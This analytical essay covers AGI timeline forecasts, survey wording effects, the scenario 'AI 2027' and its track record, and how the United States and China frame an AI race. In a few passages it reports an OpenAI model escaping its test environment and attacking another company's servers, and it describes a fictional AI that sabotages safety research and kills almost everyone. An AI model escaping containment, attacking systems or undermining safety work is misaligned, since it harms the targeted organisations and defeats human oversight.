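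*Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects to the comparison because people could go on to work with their brains when machines took over from muscles, and asks what they will do when machines take over from brains. The post interprets Narayanan as expecting a gradual path, over a few decades, to something like AGI that can replace people in much of their work. If that is what he expects, "normal" is an odd word for it, even if he is right about the speed. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on LessWrong, suggests that the essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. People may well want that, but it has no bearing on whether the essay is right.

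The most important difference between AI and electricity is that AI can help design better AI. An AI company can use a new model in its own research the day training finishes, without waiting for hospitals and law firms to reorganise, and METR's findings suggest that Anthropic benefits greatly from doing so. Narayanan answers that even recursive self-improvement would follow the usual pattern, because putting AI to work in the rest of the world would still take time. That is a good reply to forecasts of sudden economic growth, but it is less convincing about progress inside AI companies, where AI is already helping to improve AI.

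The comparison with electricity and METR's estimate can both be right, because the first describes AI's adoption and the second its abilities. Those abilities could rise explosively in a few laboratories while most offices change slowly, and the labour market would then give little warning. Narayanan and Kapoor think laws to prevent catastrophes from AGI would be premature, and prefer to make society more resilient and help AI spread. But slow adoption would not protect people from every danger. The OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment attacked another company's servers, and the attack did not depend on anyone adopting the model.

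## How wording and storytelling affect forecasts of human-level AI

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports on an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had recently published in leading AI venues. Of these, 1,714 forecast when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and their combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance by 2047. Another 774 answered much the same question about every occupation, and their combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance by 2116.

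These dates are 69 years apart, and they are in the wrong order. A surgeon's job consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task could also do the surgeon's job. Slow adoption shouldn't explain the gap either, because both questions told people to consider only what was feasible. The same thing happened in two earlier surveys:

| Survey | 50 percent chance for every task | 50 percent chance for every occupation | Gap |
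|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap, and the comparison doesn't isolate a single cause. Before giving a date for all occupations, people had to give dates for truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about a job that is very hard to automate may have led them to give later dates. Only people asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

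A second comparison isolates the effect of wording better, because Grace and colleagues assigned the wording at random. Half the researchers estimated how likely a milestone was within 10, 20 or 50 years, and the other half estimated how many years it would take for the chance to reach 10, 50 or 90 percent. Someone with a settled view should give consistent answers to both versions, but on the question about every task, the first group's forecasts reached a 50 percent chance after 34 years, in about 2057, and the second group's after 17 years, in about 2040.

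A single date from such a survey means little without the question's wording. Changes between surveys are more informative when the wording stays the same. Even the longer of the two 2023 estimates, 34 years, was shorter than the combined 2022 estimate of 37 years. Whatever dates the researchers actually believed, they probably expected faster progress than they had in 2022.

The forecasters still underestimated how quickly AI would advance in mathematics. They expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could solve a long-standing open mathematical problem, but AI solved several such problems in 2026.

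### Which date is it?

Forecasters also give different dates because they mean different things by AGI. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, sort definitions by the choices behind them, such as whether physical work counts. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak proposed testing whether a machine can go into an average American home and make coffee. Mustafa Suleyman and Michael Bhaskar proposed testing whether it can turn $100,000 into $1 million within several months. An AI could pass either test and fail the other. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that these choices express values and aren't purely technical. That is a good reason to debate which machines are worth building, but a forecaster only has to state her definition.

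Two surveys can give similar dates for human-level AI but reflect different expectations of progress, because they define the goal differently. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) reported that experts gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence around 2040 to 2050. Müller and Bostrom defined this as a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues in 2023 gave a similar date, 2047, for a much harder goal.

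The conditions attached to a forecast are also easy to leave out. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a median expert date of 2050 for AI that outperforms nine out of ten professionals at nearly all their non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost. That date is when most of the panel would agree that such AI existed, assuming that this happened before 2100. The median expert put the chance of that at 80 percent.

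Getting an unconditional date requires combining the two answers. An overall chance of 50 percent requires a conditional chance of 62.5 percent, because 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. The experts put the conditional chance at 50 percent by 2050 and 75 percent by 2065, which implies 62.5 percent by about 2057. This estimate is rough because it treats the medians of two questions as if they came from one person, but it shows that omitting the condition can shift a forecast by about seven years.

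Forecasts of AI's abilities can also seem to contradict forecasts of its economic effects when they don't. An AI researcher who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right, according to Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report that language models mostly drafted under human direction. They add that definitions explain only part of the disagreement, since people in the same organisation looking at the same data often reach very different conclusions.

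### Why detailed stories seem likely

A clear forecast can still mislead, because adding detail to a story tends to make it sound more likely. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated this in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). In July 1982 they gave questions to 115 people at a forecasting conference in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would break off relations that year. The average estimate was 0.14 percent for the break in relations and 0.47 percent for the invasion and the break together.

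This can't be right, because relations break off in every future where both events happen. The invasion gave people a reason for the break, which made it easier to imagine. Psychologists call this the *conjunction effect*. Some critics reply that people in these experiments take "probable" to mean something like "plausible", and that they make fewer mistakes when asked how many cases out of 100 fit a description. This objection is weaker for the Istanbul result, because the analysts gave numerical estimates.

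Each uncertain step added to a story about the future makes the whole story less likely. Suppose a scenario has five steps: AI learns to do most programming, AI research speeds up, a rival steals the best model, the government steps in, and superintelligence follows. If each step has an 80 percent chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all five happening is 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent. With ten such steps, it would be about 11 percent.

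Multiplying the five numbers gives a 33 percent chance that the whole story happens. Superintelligence could also arrive without any theft or government involvement, so 33 percent is too low as an estimate of the chance of superintelligence. People can also easily underestimate the later steps if they forget to assume that the earlier ones have already happened. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican nomination, gave him about even odds at each, and got a chance of about 2 percent. Trump won. One result can't prove that 2 percent was wrong, but a candidate who has cleared four hurdles is probably stronger than he looked at the start, so his odds at the fifth should be better than even.

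### How "AI 2027" came about

The AI Futures Project, a small group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. In the story, a fictional American company called OpenBrain uses AI to speed up its own research. China steals OpenBrain's model in early 2027, AI takes over programming, and about a year later it is superintelligent. When OpenBrain's staff find signs that the AI is sabotaging safety research, a committee of officials and executives votes on whether to slow down. In one ending the committee decides to continue, and in 2030 the AI kills almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the other, a slowdown of a few months is just long enough to prevent the catastrophe.

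In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, Eli Lifland describes how he and his co-authors wrote *AI 2027*. He and Kokotajlo started on the first version in early 2024, more than a year before publication. Near the end, the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote several drafts to make them more engaging. On the largest questions, such as how fast AI would improve and whether it would share human goals, the team wrote what they thought most likely. They then filled in many details they knew were improbable. Lifland recalls giving perhaps a 10 or 20 percent chance to the particular goals the AI has in the story.

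The story would also have been unrealistic if every event in it had been the most likely one at that point. Lifland gives the example of a 3 percent chance each month that something very strange happens. The best guess for any given month is that nothing strange will happen, but the chance of at least one such event over two years is 1 − 0.97²⁴, or about 52 percent, so a story without any is slightly less likely than not. He thinks the story should probably have included more strange events, though critics could have called each one absurd.

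The story also became hard to change. Kokotajlo and his coauthors forecast computing power early and copied those forecasts into the scenario. They finished their forecasts of dates much later, when moving events to 2028 or 2029 would have required a lot of rewriting. Kokotajlo's median date for AGI was 2027 when they began and 2028 by February 2025, but the story was still set in 2027.

The authors still considered 2027 one of the most likely years, which is compatible with a later median. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 5 percent chance of arriving before 2027, 15 percent in 2027, 12 percent in 2028, 10 percent in 2029 and 8 percent in 2030, with the rest spread over later decades. Her most likely year is 2027, but her median is the end of 2030.

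Newspapers missed the distinction between a most likely year and a median. In early 2026 the Guardian reported that a leading AI expert had delayed his timeline for AI's "possible destruction of humanity". AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) objects that the group never claimed to be confident about 2027, and that several articles compared its old most likely year with its new medians. Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleagues had stressed their uncertainty, and in the launch post they hoped only that the story would "rhyme with reality". But the group concedes that it hadn't displayed its medians very prominently. Putting a single year in the title also made the mistake more likely.

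Their median dates for AGI have moved a long way:

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | About 2070 | No record |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| Mid-2022 | 2029 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

The forecast dates then started to move earlier again. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) concerns an earlier milestone, the *automated coder*, which is AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using it. Kokotajlo's median for it moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August 2026, in the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the group moved its forecasts slightly earlier. It also began assuming that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down, so the August dates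 are not fully comparable with those given in January.

### What detail is good for

Lifland defends the amount of detail in *AI 2027* by arguing that a vague forecast, though more likely to be true, gives other people little to disagree with. A reader of *AI 2027* can point to the step she doesn't believe, such as the theft of the model, and say what she expects instead.

The writers of the story tried for a while to write a good ending in which people had much longer than two or three months to make AI safe, but they couldn't find a version of international politics that made it believable. This is some evidence that a long slowdown would be hard to arrange, though the writers may not have thought of the right arrangement.

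Sarma and colleagues similarly recommend using AGI forecasts as scenarios, to test whether a government is ready for several possible futures. Defence planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan in this way, without first agreeing on how likely one is, because it is plausible and would matter a great deal.

Lifland also says that a scenario feels more real to readers than an abstract argument and is easier to read to the end. He counts this as an advantage, and it does help attract attention, but it is also how the conjunction effect misleads people. Someone who reads the story but skips the forecasts in the appendices may vividly remember the bioweapon without knowing that the story's authors considered many of the details unlikely.

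### How its predictions have fared

Detailed predictions can be checked against what happened. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that progress on the scenario's quantitative predictions went at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. AI 2027 predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, would reach 85 percent by mid-2025, but it reached 74.5 percent. OpenAI's annual revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The scenario put the fictional company OpenBrain 3 to 9 months ahead of its American rivals, but the 2026 review estimates that the real lead was 2 months at most.

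In August 2026 the group raised its estimate to between 70 and 90 percent of the predicted pace. Part of the increase may be because the group had stopped counting its predictions of mid-2025 test scores, which AI had fallen well short of. The group's largest error was in predicting how much the public would care about AI. It had also expected the Chinese government to merge the country's AI projects by mid-2026, but saw no sign that it had.

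The authors graded their own work, but outside evidence also suggests they were roughly right about how useful AI would be in AI research. Their scenario had AI making software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast by October, mainly because of AI. That estimate measures something different and covers only one company, but it is hard to reconcile with the view that the scenario was fantasy.

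A forecaster can be roughly right about 2025 and 2026 and still be wrong about what comes next. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that forecasters in a survey on AI progress in 2025 were about right on test scores and too low on revenue. Their median date for AI that beats people at every cognitive task was 2030. But Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that people who expected it by 2030 did no better than people who expected it later. Forecasters can also agree about next year's scores but disagree about how much those scores mean. Epoch AI considers this a crucial difference between Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize who has argued that AGI is decades away.

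### Always twenty years away?

A common joke is that human-level AI is always twenty years away. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala checked this in *How We're Predicting AI — or Failing To* (2012). Of the 257 AI predictions they used, 95 gave a date for human-level AI, and more than a third of those dates were 15 to 25 years after the prediction. A date in that range is close enough to interest people but too distant for a wrong forecast to embarrass the forecaster soon.

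Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts. Katja Grace later found that this result came from a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. The finding about 15 to 25 years is still worth taking seriously, but it describes only a tendency, since most of the forecasters chose some other range. A collection of published predictions may also leave out people who thought AI was a century away and saw no reason to write about it.

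The joke is about dates that recede as fast as time passes. In the surveys of AI researchers, the question about every task gave waits of 45 years in 2016, 37 in 2022 and 24 in 2023, so the wait fell by 21 years in only seven years. Kokotajlo's record is more mixed. His wait fell from about 52 years in 2018 to about 5 at the end of 2022. Three years later it was still about 5, because his date had moved later by slightly more than three years. The joke would fit his forecasts if the wait were still about five years in 2030. He gave reasons for the later date, including a slowdown in the gains from pre-training, and he has since moved his forecast for automated coding earlier.

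### Forecasts that help themselves come true

Scoring predictions is harder when the prediction affects the result. Sociologists call an expectation *performative* if stating it attracts money, talent or policies that help bring it about. Harro van Lente developed the idea in *Promising Technology* (1993), and Mads Borup and colleagues reviewed later work in *The Sociology of Expectations in Science and Technology* (2006). For example, an engineer might promise that a new material will make batteries lighter. If a funder believes it, the promise becomes a target, and other laboratories start working toward it to avoid falling behind.

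Moore's law is the standard example of a forecast that an industry planned around. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed that the number of components on a chip had been doubling every year, and predicted that this would continue for at least ten years. In 1975 he changed the doubling time to two years. Chip companies began to plan around his forecast because each expected its rivals to meet the schedule. Equipment manufacturers designed machines for chips that were still years away. From the 1990s the industry published joint roadmaps listing the problems engineers would have to solve for each new generation of chips.

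Belief in the schedule helped people keep to it, but a performative forecast can only direct effort toward a goal if people believe it, and the goal still has to be physically possible. Around 2000, Intel expected processors to reach 10 gigahertz within about a decade. It had money, skilled engineers and strong reasons to succeed, but faster chips ran too hot, and speeds levelled off at roughly 5 gigahertz or less.

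AGI forecasts may help bring about what they predict by attracting money for chips and researchers. A forecast can also prompt action that makes it less likely to come true. *AI 2027* was partly a warning, and if governments respond to it by slowing AI down, the date in its title will look less accurate.

### Both near and far

In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) describes *deep hype* as promises to transform civilisation at some indefinite future time. These promises are nearly impossible to check in the present, so investment can continue for much longer than with ordinary hype, which builds up around a product and fades when the product disappoints. Belsunces Gonçalves argues that AGI's promoters present it as imminent when they want money and light regulation, and as distant enough that nobody can hold them to account. According to the paper,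 their changing dates "often reflect funding cycles" and competition between companies.

Its evidence for this is a list of statements. In 2011 Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, put the chance of AGI by 2028 at 50 percent. The list also includes Altman's "few thousand days" and Amodei's "as early as 2026". In June 2025 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said that AGI would begin to happen in 2030. But these four people were talking about several different things, so the differences between their statements don't show that anyone changed a date to suit investors. To show that, someone would have to compare each person's forecasts before and after funding rounds, or find the same person giving investors one date and regulators another.

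The same honest forecast can also make AGI seem near or far, depending on which date is quoted. Researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues gave a 10 percent chance that machines would do every task better than humans by 2027 and a 50 percent chance by 2047. A government could reasonably prepare for the first date even though most of the researchers expected a much longer wait. A company that mentions only 2027 when it wants money and only 2047 when it faces regulation would be misleading people, even though each figure is fair on its own.

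Legg's record counts against the claim that dates follow funding. In 2011, when DeepMind was a start-up, he also gave a 10 percent chance by 2018 and a 90 percent chance by 2050. Google bought DeepMind in 2014 and ChatGPT set off an investment boom in late 2022, but Legg kept roughly the same date throughout. In November 2026 he put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50 percent, with a provisional figure of 65 percent, as relayed by Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*. This forecast is bolder than the old one because it covers about 13 months instead of 17 years.

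The word "minimal" is a reason for caution, though. In 2011 Legg was asked about roughly human-level machine intelligence. By minimal AGI he means an agent that can do the kinds of cognitive things that people typically can. If that is easier to achieve, he may have kept his date partly by making the target easier.

Other people's latest forecasts are also for different targets:

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Target | Forecast |
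|---|---|---|---|
| Legg | 2011 | Roughly human-level machine intelligence | 50 percent by 2028 |
| Legg | November 2026 | Minimal AGI | 65 percent before 2028 |
| Hassabis | October 2026 | A system with the full range of human cognitive abilities | Within two to three years |
| Dwarkesh Patel | November 2026 | AI that matches the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Erdil | November 2026 | Full automation | Median of 2040 |

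Legg and Erdil could both be right, because an agent could have ordinary human abilities long before machines can do all the work in the economy. Patel and Erdil do disagree, since Erdil thinks an intelligence explosion before 2029 is unlikely. Their interests don't predict their dates well. Erdil's company works on automating jobs and would seem to benefit from early dates, but his date is the latest in the table.

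Hassabis has brought his date for AGI forward by about a year since June 2025. The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* quotes him as "updating nearer and nearer". Someone promoting AGI might say that, but an honest forecaster would also say it after the advances in mathematics and AI research in 2026, so we can't tell from the change alone which he is.

Anthropic predicted powerful AI by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* sets out a more precise, falsifiable version of that prediction and gives it about a 6 percent chance of coming true. The post gives Anthropic some credit for making a prediction at all. Both this forecast and Legg's come due within about a year, which doesn't fit the idea that AGI's promoters always set its promised arrival far in the future.

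Hassabis has proposed training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and testing whether it can work out general relativity, as Einstein had by 1915. The result would be fairly easy to judge. But almost no human could pass this test, so a system that met Legg's definition of minimal AGI in 2027 might still fail it years later.

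## How the United States and China tell the story of AI progress

People who forecast AGI disagree about when it will arrive. Officials in Washington more often ask who will build it first, which assumes that China is trying to. When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, people in the two countries explained the event very differently.

### One chip, four readings

*The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged* (Liu and Widder, 2026) examines what people said about DeepSeek in the months after its release. It compares US government documents, articles on Xinhuanet (the website of China's state news agency), posts on the American forum Reddit, and posts on Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site. In each, it looks at how people linked physical things to political stories: chips to national sovereignty, data centres to scale, and files of model weights to openness.

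The clearest example is the Nvidia H800, the chip DeepSeek used for training. Nvidia built the chip to a lower specification so that the company could sell it in China under American export controls. The table shows the dominant interpretation of the chip in each set of texts.

| Source | What the chip was | The reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| US government | A chokepoint that leaks | DeepSeek did well with chips that got past the controls |
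| Xinhuanet | A blockade that failed | Sanctions only force Chinese companies to innovate |
| Reddit | Nvidia's stock price | Efficient models might reduce demand for chips |
| Zhihu | Dependence on CUDA | DeepSeek still needed Nvidia's software for programming its chips |

A House committee accused Nvidia of designing chips "while skirting US export controls" and asked whether restricted chips were reaching China through Singapore. A Xinhuanet article accused America of trying to strangle Chinese industry. Reddit users reacted to the day Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value.

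All four readings could be largely correct. Export controls can do damage even if some chips get past them, and DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that money had never been his company's problem, but the ban on advanced chips was. The real disagreement is over whether to tighten the controls or abandon them. R1 can't settle that because nobody knows what DeepSeek would have built with unlimited chips or with none.

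Liu and Widder argue that describing AI as a race and the measures this description is used to justify reinforce each other, in a cycle they call "discursive-material articulation". Officials cite the race to justify spending, export controls and new institutions, then point to the results as proof that a race is on. For example, export controls led Nvidia to make the H800 chip, a Chinese company used it successfully, and American officials cited that success as a reason for more controls.

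Data centres followed a similar pattern. Before R1, investors and governments believed that better AI required ever more computing power, so they paid for huge data centres, which looked like evidence for the belief. R1 performed competitively while using far less computing power than most people had thought necessary. American officials nevertheless concluded that the country should build faster.

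The cycle helps to explain why new evidence rarely ends the argument. People can take poor Chinese models as a sign that the controls are working, and good ones as a sign that the controls need tightening. But Liu and Widder go too far when they say that the race isn't a fact that the commentary describes, because a race started by talk is still a race. They would also need to show that race talk caused the spending, since companies also build data centres to serve paying customers.

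Their title makes another doubtful claim, that technology enthusiasts in both countries know the arms race is "unhinged". Someone who worries about Nvidia's share price may still believe in the race. An engineer on Zhihu who points out that DeepSeek depends on CUDA may believe in it too, and that dependence is a good reason to think China is behind.

### Is China racing to AGI?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who co-wrote the first scholarly warning about race language in 2018, calls the US-China race for global dominance largely "a fiction", because a race needs at least two competitors trying to win (quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, 2025). He and the researcher Kristy Loke argued in The Wire China in 2025 that the race to AGI was between American companies, which used the fear of Chinese AGI as a justification. According to Transformer, he also calls the idea of a race to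 a decisive strategic advantage a "dangerous fiction", because acting on it could make it come true.

The evidence about the Chinese government mostly supports him. The AI+ Initiative, the government's most comprehensive AI plan, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. It aims to bring AI into existing industries to help the economy and cope with demographic problems. China's main economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. The government also hasn't pooled the country's computing power, as an all-out state project would require.

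Chinese companies also have much less money. Transformer reports that Zhipu AI had raised about $2 billion, including from its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. According to Stanford University's figures for 2025, private AI investment in America was more than 23 times China's. That comparison leaves out money from the Chinese state and what large companies such as Alibaba spend from their own profits, so the true gap is probably smaller.

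The plan's omission of AGI is only limited evidence against a secret programme, since the Manhattan Project didn't appear in any published American plan either. But a secret programme large enough to overtake the American companies would need huge amounts of chips and electricity, both of which are hard to hide.

The argument from the Chinese word for AGI is weaker still. *Tongyong rengong zhineng* can also mean "general-purpose AI", which suggests a more useful tool rather than a turning point in history. CSET's *Chinese Artificial General Intelligence Myths and Misinformation* lists the term first among the things people get wrong about China's pursuit of AGI. Chinese writers also use it in the same sense as Americans use "AGI". In an article on existential risk, Yu Huashen (2026) puts "AGI" beside the Chinese term and then retells Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*. So the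 promise in China's latest five-year plan to "explore development paths" for general AI may well refer to AGI, though "explore" doesn't suggest a crash programme.

There is much better evidence that Chinese companies want AGI. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said so. *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026) describes a leaked transcript of a private investor meeting in May 2026, in which Liang expressed his commitment to building AGI. Private remarks are usually stronger evidence than public ones, though founders also have reasons to impress investors. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist has called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea".

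Chinese models are also close behind American ones. Zhou Li (2026), a Chinese commentator, notes that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 came fourth among 189 models in one independent ranking in July. In December, Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best models available to the public. Like the evidence for the missile gap, these results show what a country can do more clearly than what it intends to do.

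These companies don't seem to be competing for lasting dominance. Moonshot, DeepSeek and Zhipu publish the weights of leading models. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute thinks Chinese companies take AGI more seriously than most people believe, but he told Thompson that they see themselves as fast followers. He said they expect American companies to do the hard work on alignment and security, and plan to build on it.

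Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke's claim that China isn't racing to AGI still seems right about the government, as far as anyone outside it can tell, but is now too broad to cover the whole country. A race can also be dangerous without being aimed at AGI. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment doubts that superintelligence would give either country a decisive advantage, but he still thinks the United States and China are in a prisoner's dilemma.

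### Is the heroic story American?

Graham Webster, who studies technology and geopolitics at Stanford, told Transformer that AGI is "a heroic narrative" in the United States, in which one laboratory or system reaches a frontier and humanity enters a new era. He doesn't see this "epic, messianic narrative" in most Chinese discussion of AI. Sheehan similarly says in his interview with Thompson that Americans react to every accident and every big mathematical result by asking whether AGI is close, whereas China's leaders look at new evidence without that conclusion in mind.

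Chinese writing about AI has heroes. Xinhua described DeepSeek's R1 with the phrase *héng kōng chū shì* (roughly, "arriving out of nowhere"), which comes from a poem Mao Zedong wrote about the Kunlun mountains. openDemocracy's *China's AI optimism is rooted in the fear of falling behind* describes how people in China see the founders of Huawei and DeepSeek as heroes. The background is the "Century of Humiliation", the period from the 1840s to the 1940s when foreign powers repeatedly defeated China. In this story, a nation catches up after others have held it back. The story doesn't require AGI or machines smarter than people.

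A better counterexample is a blog post by the DeepSeek researcher Liu Shengyu. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates part of it. Liu writes kernels, the low-level programs that let chips run AI efficiently, and expects AI to match him at this within a year. He keeps working because other companies would put him out of a job anyway, so he has "no choice but to join the cruel arms race". He imagines that AI will lead either to communism or to the world of the video game *Cyberpunk 2077*, where a few companies control almost everything, and hopes that DeepSeek's cheap, open models can help prevent the second. He also compares Anthropic controlling the most advanced AI to Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies.

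This post has nearly everything that Webster considers American: a threshold, a villain, and a small company that might save the world. It is only one example, but Zhang found that commenters on Chinese technology forums overwhelmingly supported it. Webster limited his claim to "most" of Chinese discourse, which makes it easier to defend.

On November 16, 2026, the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published an essay on global AI governance. In it, Qing Yuan (2026) warned that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraint. Qing Yuan added that during an "intelligence explosion", AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect, and could even threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

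Some Chinese readers take *zhineng baofa*, the phrase for "intelligence explosion", more loosely to mean a burst of progress. Yu's article instead uses *baozha*, the ordinary word for a bomb going off. The article describes an AI that develops its own goals and threatens humanity, which is hard to read as mere rapid progress, so Yu probably means something close to I. J. Good's idea.

The warning takes up one sentence of a long essay. Qing Yuan also discusses deepfakes, automated attacks on water and power systems, and autonomous weapons, and cites World Bank figures that a few rich countries have 87 percent of large models and 91 percent of AI venture capital. Qing Yuan blames unnamed countries for export controls and for forming exclusive clubs, but doesn't propose slowing AI down. Near the end, Qing Yuan compares AI to a "thousand-*li* horse", the horse of Chinese legend that could run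 hundreds of kilometres in a day. The comparison suggests that AI has to be controlled but shouldn't be stopped.

The essay was a change of tone from September, when China rejected American warnings about AI destroying humanity as "fearmongering", according to The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026). But a commentary by Zhong Yan (2026) on *Qiushi*'s website had already treated loss of control as a real risk in July, after OpenAI's models broke out of a test and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Zhong retold Nick Bostrom's story of a machine that turns the planet into paperclips, and blamed the incident partly on America's market-led approach to AI.

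Chinese officials and commentators can therefore tell the frightening part of the American story, but they leave out the part where a company saves everyone by developing the technology first. Qing Yuan wants governments to handle the danger through the United Nations and a new World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, and to build trust by first cooperating on less sensitive subjects such as disaster relief.

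### Running third

Describing AI progress as a race between two countries implies that every other country is either watching or behind. Zhou Li sorts countries into tiers and attributes much of Europe's position to dependence. He writes that only 13 percent of companies in the European Union use AI, and that Europe must import 60 percent of its AI chips from Nvidia. His article also describes a "model race" and an "infrastructure race", so Chinese writers do use racing language, though mostly about products and electricity rather than AGI.

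Calling Europe third hides how much the leaders depend on it. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, and American efforts to hold back Chinese AI rely on ASML not selling them to China. Zhou notes that Europe is also using Chinese open models to avoid relying on a single American supplier. A European hospital may care more about having a choice of suppliers than about where the best model comes from.

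Smaller countries often aren't trying to build the best model. Singapore and Rwanda led the writing of an *AI Playbook for Small States*, published in 2024 for a group of 108 countries with fewer than 10 million people each. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) explains that the playbook treats sovereignty as something small states achieve by pooling demand and talent. *Sovereign AI* (2025) similarly describes control over AI as a matter of degree that depends on how a country spends its money and whom it works with. On this view, a country can do well without overtaking anyone. It can also get a bad deal, since AI companies have learned to sell "sovereign" versions of their products to governments that want independence from them.

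The two-country story also leaves out disagreement inside each country. AI Now's *China in Global Tech Discourse* points out that arguments over whose technology does more harm tend to ignore Chinese people who resist it, such as gig workers who speak out about their conditions.

### Chips, capital, censorship and culture

Differences in chips and money explain much of the contrast between the two countries' stories, and do so more simply than national culture. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that it wouldn't make sense for Chinese laboratories to bet everything on scaling when they have fewer advanced chips and less capital. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, whom Thompson quotes, finds that Chinese scientists tend to imagine AGI emerging slowly, through robots that learn from the physical world. Americans are more likely to imagine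 software rapidly improving itself. Each group expects AGI to come from its own country's strengths, since China is strong in robotics but short of chips, while the United States has more chips but is weaker in robotics.

The stories also change too quickly for culture to be the main cause. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) shows that Chinese AI policy has swung between control and growth since 2017, depending on how strong the leadership thought China's technology and economy were. American officials have also changed their story. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, dismissed the idea of imminent AGI as "a distraction", and his colleague David Sacks said that winning meant getting the world to run on American technology. By September 2026, the White House said its talks with China were about "superintelligence". Chinese companies have talked more about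 AGI as they have caught up.

Censorship makes it hard to know what people in China think. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) gives R1's answers when asked which country will lead the AI race. In English, R1 compared the two countries and put America ahead for now. In Chinese, it praised the Communist Party's leadership and China's "open and cooperative attitude", and didn't name a winner. Because the same model gave both answers, the Chinese one is better evidence of what Chinese companies are allowed to publish than of what Chinese people believe.

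People censor themselves too. In his blog post, Liu Shengyu broke off his description of communism because he feared the censors. When the Chinese outlet AI Era summarised *AI 2027* within a day of its publication, it left the parts about China out of its timeline. Lawfare reports that the state has censored articles on whether China is becoming an "AI island" and suspended the social media account of Lao Dongyan, a law professor who criticised AI surveillance. If few people in China publicly describe AI as a threat to the existing order, that may be because it isn't safe to do so.

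Culture probably still affects which stories people find believable. Zhang recalls explaining Dario Amodei's views to a Chinese man who had worked around AI for years. The man was baffled that anyone could believe democracies should lead in AI just because democracy is better, and suspected there was another reason. Zhang thinks Chinese analysts look for business interests and anti-China plots behind American statements, and so miss that many of the statements are sincere. Jordan Schneider of ChinaTalk suggests that people building AI in the West grew up on science fiction about life after AGI and now think they are making it real.

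But people in China have a taste for epic stories too. Tian (2026) reports in *When China laughs at the US’ AI boom, the joke cuts both ways* that in November 2026, Chinese internet users mocked America's AI boom with posters in the style of the Cultural Revolution, including one that blamed an AI bubble on Trump and a "Gang of Four" of technology leaders. The joke works because people in China remember their own government's grand campaigns.

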